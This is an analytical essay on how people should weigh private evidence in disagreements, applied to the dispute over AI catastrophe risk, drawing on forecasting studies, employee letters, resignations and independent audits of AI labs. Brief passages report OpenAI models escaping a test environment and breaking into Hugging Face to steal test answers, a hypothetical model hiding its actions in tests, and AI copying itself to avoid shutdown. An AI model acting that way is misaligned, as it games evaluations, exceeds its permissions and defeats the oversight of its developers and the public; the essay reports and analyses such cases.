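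The researchers built seven advisers for each participant from the participant's own record. Two differed from the participant in accuracy, one 20 percentage points higher and one 20 points lower. Two differed in confidence by the same margins, and two in how closely their confidence tracked their accuracy. The last, called the "Alter Ego", matched the participant in all three respects, which made it nearly an exact peer. In the first experiment, 46 people had to learn what each adviser was like from feedback over 54 trials. In the second, the researchers told 43 people about the adviser's abilities and their own.

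Zonca and his co-authors compared participants' final answers with those of a statistical model that made the best use of everything the participant knew at that point. Participants adapted to the different advisers, and advice generally made them more accurate. But they gave too much weight to their own judgment and confidence, even when they had a full description of both parties, and they fell furthest short of the model with the better advisers. The researchers conclude that the problem is "not ignorance but flawed information processing".

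This makes wariness a less convincing excuse, because the researchers took care not to present the advisers as having intentions, though people may be wary out of habit even when there is no reason to be. It also bears on what peers ought to do. The model weighed how sure each party was by that party's own standards, so it did not split the difference with the Alter Ego on every trial. Being 80 per cent sure is a stronger signal from someone who usually says 50 than from someone who usually says 90. Ruth and Sam could compare their insights in the same way. If this is one of Ruth's strongest convictions and a middling one of Sam's, and both have a record of being right more often when they are surer, both can accept that as a reason to lean towards Ruth.

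### Each side thinks the other is biased

People in a long dispute often attribute it to the other side's bias. According to Machuca, cognitive psychology has found that we overestimate our own abilities and mistakenly believe other people are more prone to bias than we are. The second tendency is known as the bias blind spot.

If nearly everyone thinks the other person is the biased one, Ruth's conviction that Sam is biased is very weak evidence that he is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the less biased person in a dispute accuses the other of bias 90 per cent of the time, and the more biased person does so 75 per cent of the time. Ruth's accusation then raises the probability that she is the less biased of the two from 50 per cent to 55. If Sam accuses her as well, the probability returns to 50. The two accusations cancel, just as matching claims about the disputed question do.

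Kelly is right that two people can accuse each other of bias with equal conviction without being equally biased. Two drivers may both say that they are better than average when only one of them is. A finding about people in general doesn't show that Ruth and Sam are equally biased. Similarly, the average weight of 0.27 doesn't show that each of Yaniv's students was wrong to rely on their own memory, because those who knew more were entitled to adjust their answers less.

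Because of the blind spot, Ruth would probably feel impartial whether or not she was biased, so that feeling is no ground for thinking she is less biased than Sam. This doesn't give her a reason to believe they are equally biased. She can still have other grounds for thinking she is less biased, such as Sam having a stake in the answer when she has none. Kelly's reply is useful because it gives them both a reason to look for such evidence instead of assuming they are equally biased.

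It is uncertain how far people's trust in themselves reflects their ability. Yaniv's better-informed students relied on themselves more in all three of his studies. But among the people who had noticed nothing in their second and third experiments, Trouche and colleagues found no relation between how accurate people were and how much they discounted the other answer. The difference may come from the questions, since Yaniv's students varied a great deal in their knowledge of dates, and guesses about life expectancy may vary less. Zonca and his co-authors found that how well people used advice depended on how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who wants to settle a dispute by how certain they feel, because the people whose feelings are the poorest guide may also be the least able to notice it.

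## What private grounds do the two sides of the AI-risk dispute cite?

Experts' estimates of the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Nobody can look up whether it will, the way Yaniv could look up when the Suez Canal opened. Some people on each side cite grounds that they cannot or do not share, such as facts about unreleased systems or a sense of how fast the world usually changes. But most of what they say publicly consists of arguments that anyone can examine.

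### Opponents who heard each other out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people chosen because they had predicted unusually well in earlier contests. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, and the chance that it would cause human extinction at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster said 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

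Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them. To investigate, the institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds.

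The study had 22 participants. The 11 "sceptics" had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for instance, the population stayed below a million for a million years.

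For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views. The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk beforehand, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

| Group | Median hours spent | Opening median | Closing median | Closing range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
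| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in the table had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

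Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each group described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. Both groups' lists of reasons for calm included that killing everyone is hard and that many things would have to go wrong together. Both groups' lists of reasons for worry included rapid progress and the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend (the alignment problem). Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, perhaps like the insight that van Inwagen thought Lewis lacked.

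The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. With the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer would reassure or alarm both sides, so it would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

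Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of later moving to 1 per cent, that possibility alone would put their estimate above 0.1 per cent. So anyone who starts very low must expect most future evidence to change their estimate little.

### What kept them apart

Despite their different headline figures, the two groups agreed about some long-run outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that AI would outperform people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30 and 40 per cent, that AI would cause one of a group of very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But they disagreed about speed. The median concerned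 participant said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of this to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants began with the observation that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see real systems do dangerous things.

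These starting points can be communicated, since each group could describe the other's, but a person may be unable to explain why one comparison seems so much more apt than the other. Rosenberg and colleagues say that their results raise the question of how much beliefs about AI risk depend on explicit argument and how much on "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" or influences unconnected with evidence. They don't answer it, so the study is weak evidence that private insight separates the groups.

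The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that private insight explains all of it. The closing medians correspond to odds of 1:4 and about 1:830, which differ by a factor of roughly 208. If the groups had started with the same opinion and read the public arguments in the same way, private evidence would have to account for the whole factor, for example with a likelihood ratio of about 14 in each direction. Ruth's insight had a ratio of 4, so each side would need almost two independent insights as strong as hers, on a question where nobody has been able to check one. Different starting opinions are a simpler explanation for most of the gap.

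The participants expressed little confidence in their own hunches. One concerned participant called her forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and a sceptic doubted that anyone could forecast so far ahead reliably. Others admitted they were guessing about technical matters outside their field.

Participants gave weight to other people's judgment, mainly that of their own side. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would see a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of surprising news. But each participant already knew that 11 thoughtful people on the other side disagreed, and hardly changed their own view.

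The superforecasters could cite their records of success, which are better grounds than a hunch. But most of the evidence for their skill comes from geopolitical questions that were resolved within two years, and their record on AI is poor. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary summary, the institute's September 2025 follow-up showed that both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had greatly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to AI benchmark results that did happen. This is evidence against the sceptics' sense of how fast AI is advancing, but they could still be right about how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone.

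### Where the public arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, released from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including premises that the argument needed but the guest never stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

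The researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and in 82 per cent of pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. In the contradictory pairs, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
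|---|---|---|
| Factual claims about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluations of what is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |

The speakers disagree mainly about what AI will do and why, and much less about how things stand now or what would be good. Withheld facts could still influence their views without causing open disagreement about the present, because a guest who has promised an employer to keep something quiet won't mention it on a podcast. Koçak and colleagues note that they studied the reasoning people express, which may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions.

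They also found that 76 per cent of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Unstated premises are different from private evidence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, argued that keeping a superintelligent AI safe forever would be like writing the most complex program ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. His argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, which a listener can supply and check.

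Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued on the same podcast that the dangers are overstated. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, giving engineers time to build safeguards. He thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AIs, as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and says that defences have followed new technologies throughout history. LeCun's decades of research may well give him a feel for what machines can't do, but he doesn't ask anyone to rely on it in these arguments. An opponent can dispute each step, as Yampolskiy in effect did when he said that extinction leaves no second chance.

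Koçak and colleagues' catalogue of the causal stories on each side gives the same impression. Among the pessimists, 12 speakers described a superintelligence pursuing goals that leave no room for humans. Among the optimists, 10 saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near term, and others argued that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. These stories are public, though a speaker may find one compelling because of a private insight.

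### Facts that insiders keep back

Employees of AI companies have the clearest claim to private evidence, because they work with systems that outsiders haven't seen. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public. Broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from speaking up. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and some feared retaliation.

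They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and not release confidential information unnecessarily.

The signatories cited public statements by AI companies, governments and other experts to show that the risks are serious, up to and including human extinction. They mentioned the hidden information to argue that employees should be free to talk, and never said that it shows AI to be more dangerous than outsiders think. A reader may still infer that the information worried the people who had seen it, but that inference is weak because the signatories were a small, self-selected group and many colleagues with similar access did not sign.

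One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, complained that the signatories concentrated on legal protection and said too little about the problems with AI that need urgent attention. Much of the case about AI's dangers involves no secrets, so his criticism is partly fair, but it is less fair about the confidential part, which the signatories were asking for permission to discuss.

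In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, a much larger group asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their main premise is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

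Staff who watch AI systems do research every day are best placed to judge how close this is. But the letter contains no previously undisclosed facts, and its signatories don't ask to be believed because of where they work. Anthropic had published its own evidence the month before, including the claim that its Claude models were writing most of the code it merged.

Other people drew the inference from the employees' open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told readers that, whatever else they concluded, they should believe many employees expect automated research soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought the letter read almost like a call for help, although he told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

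Signing the letter is weak evidence of what someone privately believes about catastrophe. Mowshowitz explains that the drafters left out the full extent of the danger so that people could sign without accepting any particular view of it. He reproduces a count that put the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The other employees might disagree with the letter or might never have seen it.

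Some signatories gave their own reasons, and outsiders can check some of these more easily than others. A DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well now, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Anyone can assess that argument. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, and now rather wishes it were harder. His remark suggests that he has seen such improvements arrive faster than he likes, but he gave no details that would let readers check this impression. He offered the remark to explain why he had signed, not as proof.

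### When hidden facts come out

The letter followed an incident that shows how private evidence can become public. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Once OpenAI published its account, optimists and pessimists could argue about the same event. The sceptics of 2023 had asked for an example of a dangerous act by a real system, and this came close, although escaping to cheat on a test is much less serious than trying to wipe out humanity.

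OpenAI's reassurances about the incident also rested on private facts. The company told Fortune that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the research system. Readers in July had to take the company's word for this, just as readers of Penington's remark have to take his. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in calming people down.

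Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a private reaction to a public security breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called it the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. The feeling may explain why he spoke when he did, but people who didn't share it could evaluate his proposal using what OpenAI had disclosed.

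### A resignation and what it revealed

When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he cited private knowledge of what AI developers believe about its risks. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

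Coxon offered this as a reason for the public to worry, but he was passing on other people's opinions and didn't say he had seen a secret result. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale. He based his case for future danger on progress that he said everybody had witnessed, and on the pressure on companies to race one another.

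Opinions are easier to check than secret results because the people who hold them can confirm them. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied in public that Coxon was right about what people there believe. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His reply doesn't confirm what unnamed executives say in private, and it adds no evidence about the danger beyond his own judgment.

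Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, and at OpenAI and Anthropic together for three years, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) suggests that he had seen something alarming during three years at Anthropic alone. But he told an interviewer that he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that pressure to win would make companies cut corners later.

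That observation deserves some credit because it goes against the rest of his message. It is also first-hand, unlike his report of other people's fears, and it favours the more hopeful side, or at least the view that Anthropic has behaved responsibly. It covers only what one person noticed in four months, so it can't show that nobody at the company ever cut corners.

Coxon also denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt, and noted that he left Anthropic before his shares vested. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether AI companies benefit from drawing attention to existential risk among the questions that divide people. Someone who thinks they do may see an insider's warning as an advertisement for the product's power. Coxon's loss of his shares makes that reading of his own warning less plausible, but it doesn't show why his former colleagues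 express fear.

### Unease, experience and blind spots

Some grounds for worry are private because the people who have them can't say exactly what worries them. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" probably had "a general sense of uneasiness" with many causes. Such unease could be a tacit skill, like a mechanic's feeling that an engine sounds wrong, or a mood that spreads among colleagues who read the same news. Krueger was guessing about other people, and the signatories themselves mostly gave arguments.

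The sceptics' trust that change will be slow gives them a comparable reason for calm. Someone who has seen many predicted upheavals arrive late, or not at all, may doubt the next one before she can say what is wrong with the prediction. Sceptics in the 2023 project argued that theoretical predictions have a bad record and named the demonstrations that would change their minds, rather than asking opponents to defer to this feeling.

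Bristow and colleagues describe a third group, which they label Ethics, but they stress that the label is a stereotype and that many people don't fit it. People in this group care most about harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, and tend to think that an uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. They complain that researchers who focus on extinction come mostly from a narrow range of elite universities and affluent backgrounds, and that this makes those researchers unable to appreciate the importance of some social problems.

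The claim that people with a certain experience see something others miss is close to a claim of private insight. Members of the group offer it to others, usually as a reason to distrust their opponents' priorities. Their opponents reply that the group dismisses the danger of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. Bristow and colleagues also report that the two groups start from different values and expect different risks. An insight into which harms matter most could justify spending more money on present injustice without being evidence that a future catastrophe is less likely.

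## What should follow when both sides of the AI-risk dispute cite private grounds?

Among the private grounds that people cite about AI, intuitions about a catastrophe that has never happened come closest to cancelling each other out. Some people feel that a superintelligent AI would slip out of human control and others feel that engineers would cope, but neither group has ever seen such a case. Both lack the feedback that makes a baker's touch reliable, so a third person has no reason to trust one feeling more than the other.

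When both sides cite withheld facts, their claims offset each other only until someone checks the facts. If one employee says that unpublished tests went badly and another says they went well, an outsider may have to give the two claims equal weight, but an auditor can read the results.

A researcher's feel for how fast AI is advancing lies somewhere in between. It can be compared with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used Anthropic's most capable unreleased model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Yet METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025. Both figures could be right, because a programmer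 who writes code faster may still wait weeks for a model to train. But anyone who judged the whole company's speed by the staff's sense of their own would have greatly overestimated it.

Personal information, such as being sober and rested, matters as little here as it did between van Inwagen and David Lewis.

### A worked example

Suppose the public evidence gives a probability of 5 per cent to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Ruth, who now works at an AI company, has seen unpublished tests in which a model hid what it was doing. Her colleague Sam has seen other unpublished tests, in which the safeguards stopped every attempt at misuse. Ruth's facts favour the claim by a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and her intuition favours it by a ratio of 2. Sam's facts and intuition are equally strong evidence against it. If each person's facts and intuition are independent, their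 private grounds have a combined ratio of 5 (2.5 × 2), which gives Ruth a probability of 20.8 per cent and Sam a probability of 1.0 per cent.

| What a third person accepts | Combined ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public evidence | 1 | 5.0% |
| All of Ruth's grounds and none of Sam's | 5 | 20.8% |
| All of Sam's grounds and none of Ruth's | 1/5 | 1.0% |
| Everything both of them claim | 1 | 5.0% |
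| Both intuitions, and Ruth's facts after an audit confirms only hers | 2.5 | 11.6% |
| Both intuitions, and Sam's facts after an audit confirms only his | 1/2.5 | 2.1% |

In the last two rows the intuitions cancel, and the facts the auditor couldn't confirm get no weight. If the auditor confirmed both sets of facts, the answer would be 5 per cent again.

This is roughly right even if the intuitions differ somewhat in strength. If Sam's intuition had a ratio of only 1.5 against the claim, the figure in the fourth row would rise from 5 per cent to 6.6, a much smaller change than either audit makes. If Ruth's unease is just her reaction to the tests she saw, it adds no evidence to the facts she already has, and she should have been at 11.6 per cent before she spoke to Sam.

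A return to 5 per cent supports neither caution nor calm. It may reassure someone who feared the worst and alarm someone who thought the subject silly, but the figure comes entirely from the public evidence, which the two sides also dispute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the sceptics ended with a median of 0.12 per cent and the concerned participants with 20 per cent. If those medians reflected the public evidence alone, cancelling the private evidence would leave them unchanged. If an auditor then confirmed Ruth's facts and not Sam's, the sceptics would move to 0.3 per cent and the concerned participants to 38.5 per cent, but the ratio between their odds would stay the same.

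### Are insiders and outsiders peers?

Ruth and Sam work at the same company, but many disputes about AI risk are between people who have seen unreleased systems and people who haven't. One could object that the two groups were never peers, so their claims shouldn't cancel out.

Gregory Lewis (not the David Lewis who disagreed with van Inwagen) describes a case that supports the objection in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Suppose somebody in the early 1940s asked whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than any then in use. Explosives experts would generally have said no. Manhattan Project physicists, who were secretly building the atomic bomb, would have said yes. An outsider who went by the majority of explosives experts would have been badly wrong.

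Lewis suggests that an outsider might choose between such groups by asking whether members of one changed their minds after talking to the other, or by looking at what a third party with access to both decided. In his example, the American and German governments acted as though the physicists were right.

METR's researchers have played a similar role for Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected AI to be speeding up research substantially, and that another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. This conclusion is more credible coming from researchers who had doubted it than from people who already believed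 it.

Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have changed their minds sooner. Employees who knew the hidden information had been saying in public that it was alarming, and he asks why anyone was surprised when it was. This is a fair point, but Anthropic's official account was calmer than some of its private analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that a factor above two seemed plausible. Readers who trusted the public version therefore had some excuse for being surprised in November.

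Insiders also have an advantage on only part of the question. Suppose that a catastrophe can happen only if AI takes over most AI research, that outsiders think this 40 per cent likely, and that an insider's facts raise the figure to 80. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe after such a takeover at 30 per cent would raise their overall estimate of catastrophe from 12 per cent to 24. A sceptic who puts that chance at 0.5 per cent would go from 0.2 per cent to 0.4. Both accept the insider's facts, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 60.

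Podcast guests seem to disagree in much this way. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but differ over how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Working at an AI company gives better evidence about how fast AI will improve, but little about whether people could recover. An auditor also deals mostly with claims about present facts. The guests nearly always stated such claims openly, but left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

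So an insider may be much better placed than an outsider to judge how capable an unreleased model is, but still be only the outsider's peer on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Who joins, who leaves and who gains

People who join an AI company mostly expect AI to become powerful and think it better to help build it than to stay away. People who think the technology is hype, or that nobody should build it, usually work elsewhere. The staff's agreement therefore partly reflects who applied. Gregory Lewis sees the same effect among philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God although most philosophers don't, and he discounts their agreement for that reason.

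Resignations are selective in a different way, because the most worried employees are the most likely to leave and talk to reporters. Suppose that a company has 1,000 researchers, and that 30 of them would resign and warn the public if the hidden facts were alarming. If the facts were reassuring, 10 would still do so, because some people find almost anything alarming. A reader who hears of one resignation learns almost nothing, since there would be at least one in either case. She needs to know whether the total is closer to 10 or 30. By the same reasoning, the calm of those who stay is weak evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

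Selection weakens both sides' claims without showing that either is false. A reader can partly correct for it by asking what a person thought before seeing the private evidence. An employee who joined a company as an optimist and became worried there provides stronger evidence than one who was worried on arrival.

Money and reputation raise similar doubts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that, in the month of METR's report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever. People who warn about AI can also have something at stake, such as donors, readers or a reputation for having seen the danger first.

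A company has a stake in its models being thought safe, so its reassurances about them are weak evidence and its warnings are stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company calls its models safe 95 per cent of the time when they are and 80 per cent of the time when they aren't. Its reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. It would warn of danger 20 per cent of the time when there was some and 5 per cent of the time when there wasn't, so its warning has a ratio of 4. The reverse holds for a campaigner with the opposite stake, whose reassurance would be stronger evidence than her warnings.

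It often isn't clear which way financial incentives push. News that AI is rapidly speeding up Anthropic's research might please investors but also make regulators nervous. Gregory Lewis asks people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" A sceptic who says that employees exaggerate the power of their products has to ask what her own audience rewards. Lewis also points out that a biased source can still be informative. A drug company wants favourable results, but it finds them more easily for a drug that works.

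Selection and money therefore give a third person a reason to want an audit, but no general reason to take one side's word over the other's.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The main way to check withheld facts without publishing them is to show them to an outsider. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. That month both companies also signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the signatories promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and doesn't say how the reviews should work.

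Anthropic picked Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work itself and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. An open letter from a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but says the agreements give less access than Altman promised.

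The companies and the evaluators have also argued about who decides what is published. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

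The companies' worry is reasonable, since an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. But the facts that would help a rival are often the ones that would show how dangerous a model is.

METR's work at Anthropic, which began before these pledges and is separate from them, shows how much an audit can settle. Its conclusions partly supported each side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set.

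METR was free to publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR.

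As a result, the public has the auditor's word but not much more evidence. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* gives in German, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. How much this matters depends on how far a reader trusts the auditor. In the worked example, a reader who is 90 per cent sure that the auditor was right about Ruth's facts, and gives them no weight if the auditor was wrong, should be at 11 per cent. If she is only half sure, she should be at 8.3 per cent.

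It is harder to trust an auditor when the evidence needs interpreting. A financial auditor can check whether a payment appears in a company's accounts, but METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. An auditor with different views about AI might have read the same data differently. Companies could reduce this problem by admitting two auditors, one chosen by each side, and letting both report where they disagree.

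Auditors can also see only what the company gives them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in what they had. Auditors who need an invitation also have a reason to avoid offending the company. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but said they had been careful not to deter companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

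Even a frank auditor with full access would be limited by current testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results mean much outside the specific settings in which researchers test a model. An auditor can confirm that Sam's safeguards passed their tests, but may have no way to confirm Sam's view that the tests show the safeguards will hold in the world.

### Employees who speak up

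Employees can tell evaluators and regulators things that the company doesn't volunteer. The staff who wrote the 2024 open letter wanted anonymous channels for this purpose, and they have since gained partial protection. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers within the company. It gives much less protection to employees who want to talk to an outside evaluator.

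In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

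Outsiders can't tell from this who is right about the dismissals. But if employees are afraid, their silence is no longer evidence that all is well. Fear also weakens audits, because evaluators rely on interviews to learn which records to ask for. In the evaluators' letter, more than 200 researchers ask for protection from retaliation as well as independent control of findings.

### Forecasts and bets

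Nobody can audit an intuition, but the person who has it can turn it into a written forecast that others can score. As a small example, Greenblatt's forecast was specific enough for people to see that METR's estimate was well above it.

A forecast is harder to score when people disagree about what it predicted. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI rapidly automates its own development. On Mowshowitz's reading of METR's report, the real speedup is several months ahead of that scenario. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the scenario predicted, and that at OpenAI the gap widened between June and October 2026.

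Both may be partly right, since METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks and Naam looked at messy everyday work. He also says that Anthropic, the company METR studied, hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for it. His argument is a reminder that some hidden facts favour the sceptics when they come out.

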